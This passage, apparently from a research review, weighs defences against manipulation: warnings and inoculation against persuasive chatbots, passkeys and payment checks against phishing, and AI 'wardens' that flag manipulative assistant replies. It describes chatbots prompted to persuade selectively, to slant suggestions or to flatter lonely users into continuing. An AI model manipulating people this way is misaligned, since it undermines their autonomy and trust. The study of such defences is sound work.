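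Even with accurate labels, 40.5% of the participants' messages showed no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives. Smith and colleagues worry that such an interface could implicitly reassure people that it is safe to keep talking to a chatbot they should leave.

### One notice for everyone

Much of the benefit may come from telling people that a chatbot might be trying to persuade them. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans talked to models instructed to change their political views. Some first read a short paragraph explaining that companies and others can prompt models to persuade, and that the models may then present information selectively. This warning reduced the change in people's views by about 46%. In one of the two experiments, some participants were also told which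 side the model would argue for, but this made no significant difference.

Showing such a notice does not require software to read anyone's conversation. The notice also barely affected people's trust in AI generally. But because it appears before every conversation, it cannot identify the manipulative ones. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether it also makes people resist accurate advice. Their participants read it once, just before the conversation, but people who saw it every day would probably stop reading it.

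### Inoculation and how long it lasts

A warning can also include practice. Inoculation shows people a weakened example of manipulation and explains the trick, so that they can recognize the real thing. The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in 1961 by analogy with vaccines (*From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, 2026).

Most of the evidence concerns misinformation. *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed 33 experiments with about 37,000 people and found that inoculation games and videos made participants better at telling manipulative content from reliable content. This result is better than that of the small PhishGuru experiment described earlier, where people who had read anti-phishing material also rejected many real websites.

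The effect fades, though estimates of how fast vary. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 people. A written message about climate misinformation still had an effect after 29 days, but it was less than half as large as at first. The effect of a game was no longer significant after nine days. In the last experiment, a video about emotional manipulation retained 78% of its effect after 29 days. Showing people a second video nine days after the first, to remind them how the technique works, preserved the whole effect.

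What people remembered predicted lasting resistance better than how motivated they felt, which may be why a quiz immediately after the lesson matters. Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation interventions decay rapidly without an immediate posttest*, found that the benefit disappears quickly without such a quiz. Researchers who test people straight away may therefore make an intervention look more durable than it would be in ordinary use.

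A field study on Instagram suggests a much longer effect, though it is less reliable than the one-month results. Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026), in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, showed young British users a 19-second video about fearmongering. Within ten days, 59.6% of the viewers who answered a quiz could spot the manipulation in a headline, compared with 38.2% of a control group. Five months later the gap was still about 22 points. But only about 1% of users answered, the quiz was a single question with two options, and Instagram did not allow true random assignment. The quiz also went only to viewers who had watched at least half of the video, who may already have been more interested in the subject.

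These studies mostly measure whether people recognize manipulation when a researcher asks them to judge it. Phishing simulations similarly try to prepare people in advance, and at UC San Diego Health the training reduced clicks by only 1.7 percentage points. Preparation did not clearly work against chatbots either. In the AI Watchdog study, the unaided group followed 71.7% of the slanted suggestions, compared with 60.0% for people who read a briefing on manipulative techniques and 59.3% for those who also wrote an example of their own. Neither difference from the unaided group was statistically significant, but with 30 people in each group the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

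### Logins that a fake page cannot steal

An employer can also limit the harm when an employee makes a mistake. Suppose the billing clerk clicks a link in a phishing email and reaches a perfect copy of her hospital's login page. If she logs in with a password, the attacker has it as soon as she types it. A six-digit code from her phone may not protect her account, because the fake page can ask for that too and the attacker can use it before it expires.

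A passkey replaces the password she could give away. Berladskyy and Aßmuth (2026) explain in *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication* that her device stores a private key and the hospital's server stores a matching public key. When she logs in, the server sends a challenge, her device signs it with the private key, and the server checks the signature. The device ties the key to the real site's address, so it will not produce a valid login for the fake page, however convincing the page looks. Berladskyy and Aßmuth conclude that attacks on passkeys are possible but take substantial effort and resources.

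In 2022, attackers sent employees of the internet company Cloudflare text messages that linked to a fake login page. Cloudflare reports in *The mechanics of a sophisticated phishing scam and how we stopped it* (2022) that three employees entered their passwords, which the attackers then tried to use. The attackers could not get in because every employee had to log in with a physical security key, which works on the same principle as a passkey. At around the same time, a very similar attack succeeded against another technology company, Twilio.

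This is Cloudflare's own account of its success, and the company sells security products. The two companies may also have differed in other ways. Still, the attackers had employees' real passwords and failed, which is more direct evidence than a lower click rate in a simulation. Cloudflare also didn't need to know in advance which three employees would be fooled.

Many employers have yet to make this change. FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026), from the industry group behind the technology, reports that 68% of surveyed organizations with at least 500 employees are deploying or testing passkeys for staff, but that 57% still rely on methods open to phishing for employees' everyday logins. Attackers can also still steal passwords that an employer keeps as a backup.

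### Payment checks and quick reports

A passkey does not help when a clerk believes a fake invoice, logs in as herself and pays it. A second person can stop that payment if the system requires two approvals for large sums or for any change to a supplier's bank details. The second person should call the supplier on a number already on file, because the attacker will answer the number on the fake invoice.

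A second check on a payment catches more fraud only if it is independent of the first. If two people each miss one fake invoice in ten and check separately, about one in a hundred gets through. If the second person approves whatever the first has signed, one in ten still gets through. These figures are only illustrative, and the case for payment checks rests more on this reasoning than on field trials. The drawback is easier to predict than the benefit, because every genuine payment above the threshold takes longer, and an urgent one may have to wait until a colleague is available.

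A quick report also limits the damage after a mistake. If the clerk can report a mistake with a single button, the IT department can block the fake site and reset her password before the attacker gets far. According to an account on Hi-Network, employees' reports alerted Cloudflare to the attack, and the company then blocked the fake site.

### False alarms

Whether a warden does more good than harm depends on how often assistants manipulate people. Suppose 10 of 100 conversations are manipulative. At the rates in the study by Wachowiak and colleagues, a warden would prevent three or four bad decisions in those 10 and spoil about eight good ones in the other 90. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, a warden does more good than harm only when at least one conversation in five is manipulative.

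That threshold is rough because, with so few conversations, the true loss with honest assistants could be close to zero or twice as large. The two mistakes also rarely do equal harm. A person who refuses an honest request for a folder can change her mind a minute later, but she can't take her files back after giving a malicious program her home folder. For now, it makes more sense to turn a warden on for a conversation with a seller or a request for sensitive access than to run it all day.

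AI Watchdog raised about four alerts per participant on the 18 replies that were meant to be neutral, although human reviewers found manipulation in only 2% of such replies. At that alert rate, an entirely honest conversation of 28 replies would trigger about six alerts.

### Trusting and paying attention to the warden

Participants rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5. That trust is useful when the warden is right, but the warden also advises the user privately, and a bad one could steer her as effectively as the assistant could. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that it might treat some groups or values as more suspicious than others. A user may also take the absence of a warning as approval. Poonsiriwong and colleagues designed their warden to work independently because one supplied by the company that runs the assistant would reflect that company's interests.

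A warden also has to read everything, including what the user writes about her health, her debts or her marriage. If it keeps notes, it will gradually build the profile it was supposed to make unnecessary. It should delete each conversation after checking it, and preferably run on the user's own device. AI Watchdog sent each exchange to the researchers' server, where it used a 70-billion-parameter model, far too large for an ordinary laptop. But in simulations by Wachowiak and colleagues, with AI models playing the users, one of the best wardens had only 4 billion parameters. If it does as well with real people, users may be able to get protection without sending their conversations to a server.

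### People who need more help

Giving everyone the same warning doesn't protect everyone equally. In the AI Watchdog study, people who trusted AI more also followed more of the slanted suggestions, though the researchers measured trust only afterwards. Someone who trusts the assistant completely may dismiss every warning. Warnings guided by individual predictions, like those of the Phishing Funnel Model, might protect that person better, but they require the employer to predict the person's behavior.

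Passkeys and payment checks, by contrast, give the most protection to the employees who are easiest to fool. An employee who would type her password into any convincing page gains far more from a passkey than a colleague who never would, and nobody has to find out which employee is which. But an employee who shares a computer, has no suitable phone or finds the setup confusing may need a physical key and help using it. The employer can offer both to anyone who asks, without recording why.

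Other needs are harder to meet this way. A warden might warn a lonely user that a chatbot is flattering her to keep her talking, but it can't give her anyone else to talk to. Users could choose stronger protection, such as a delay before any purchase or a friend who must approve large payments. This requires no profile, but users must recognize that they need help, and some of the people most at risk won't.
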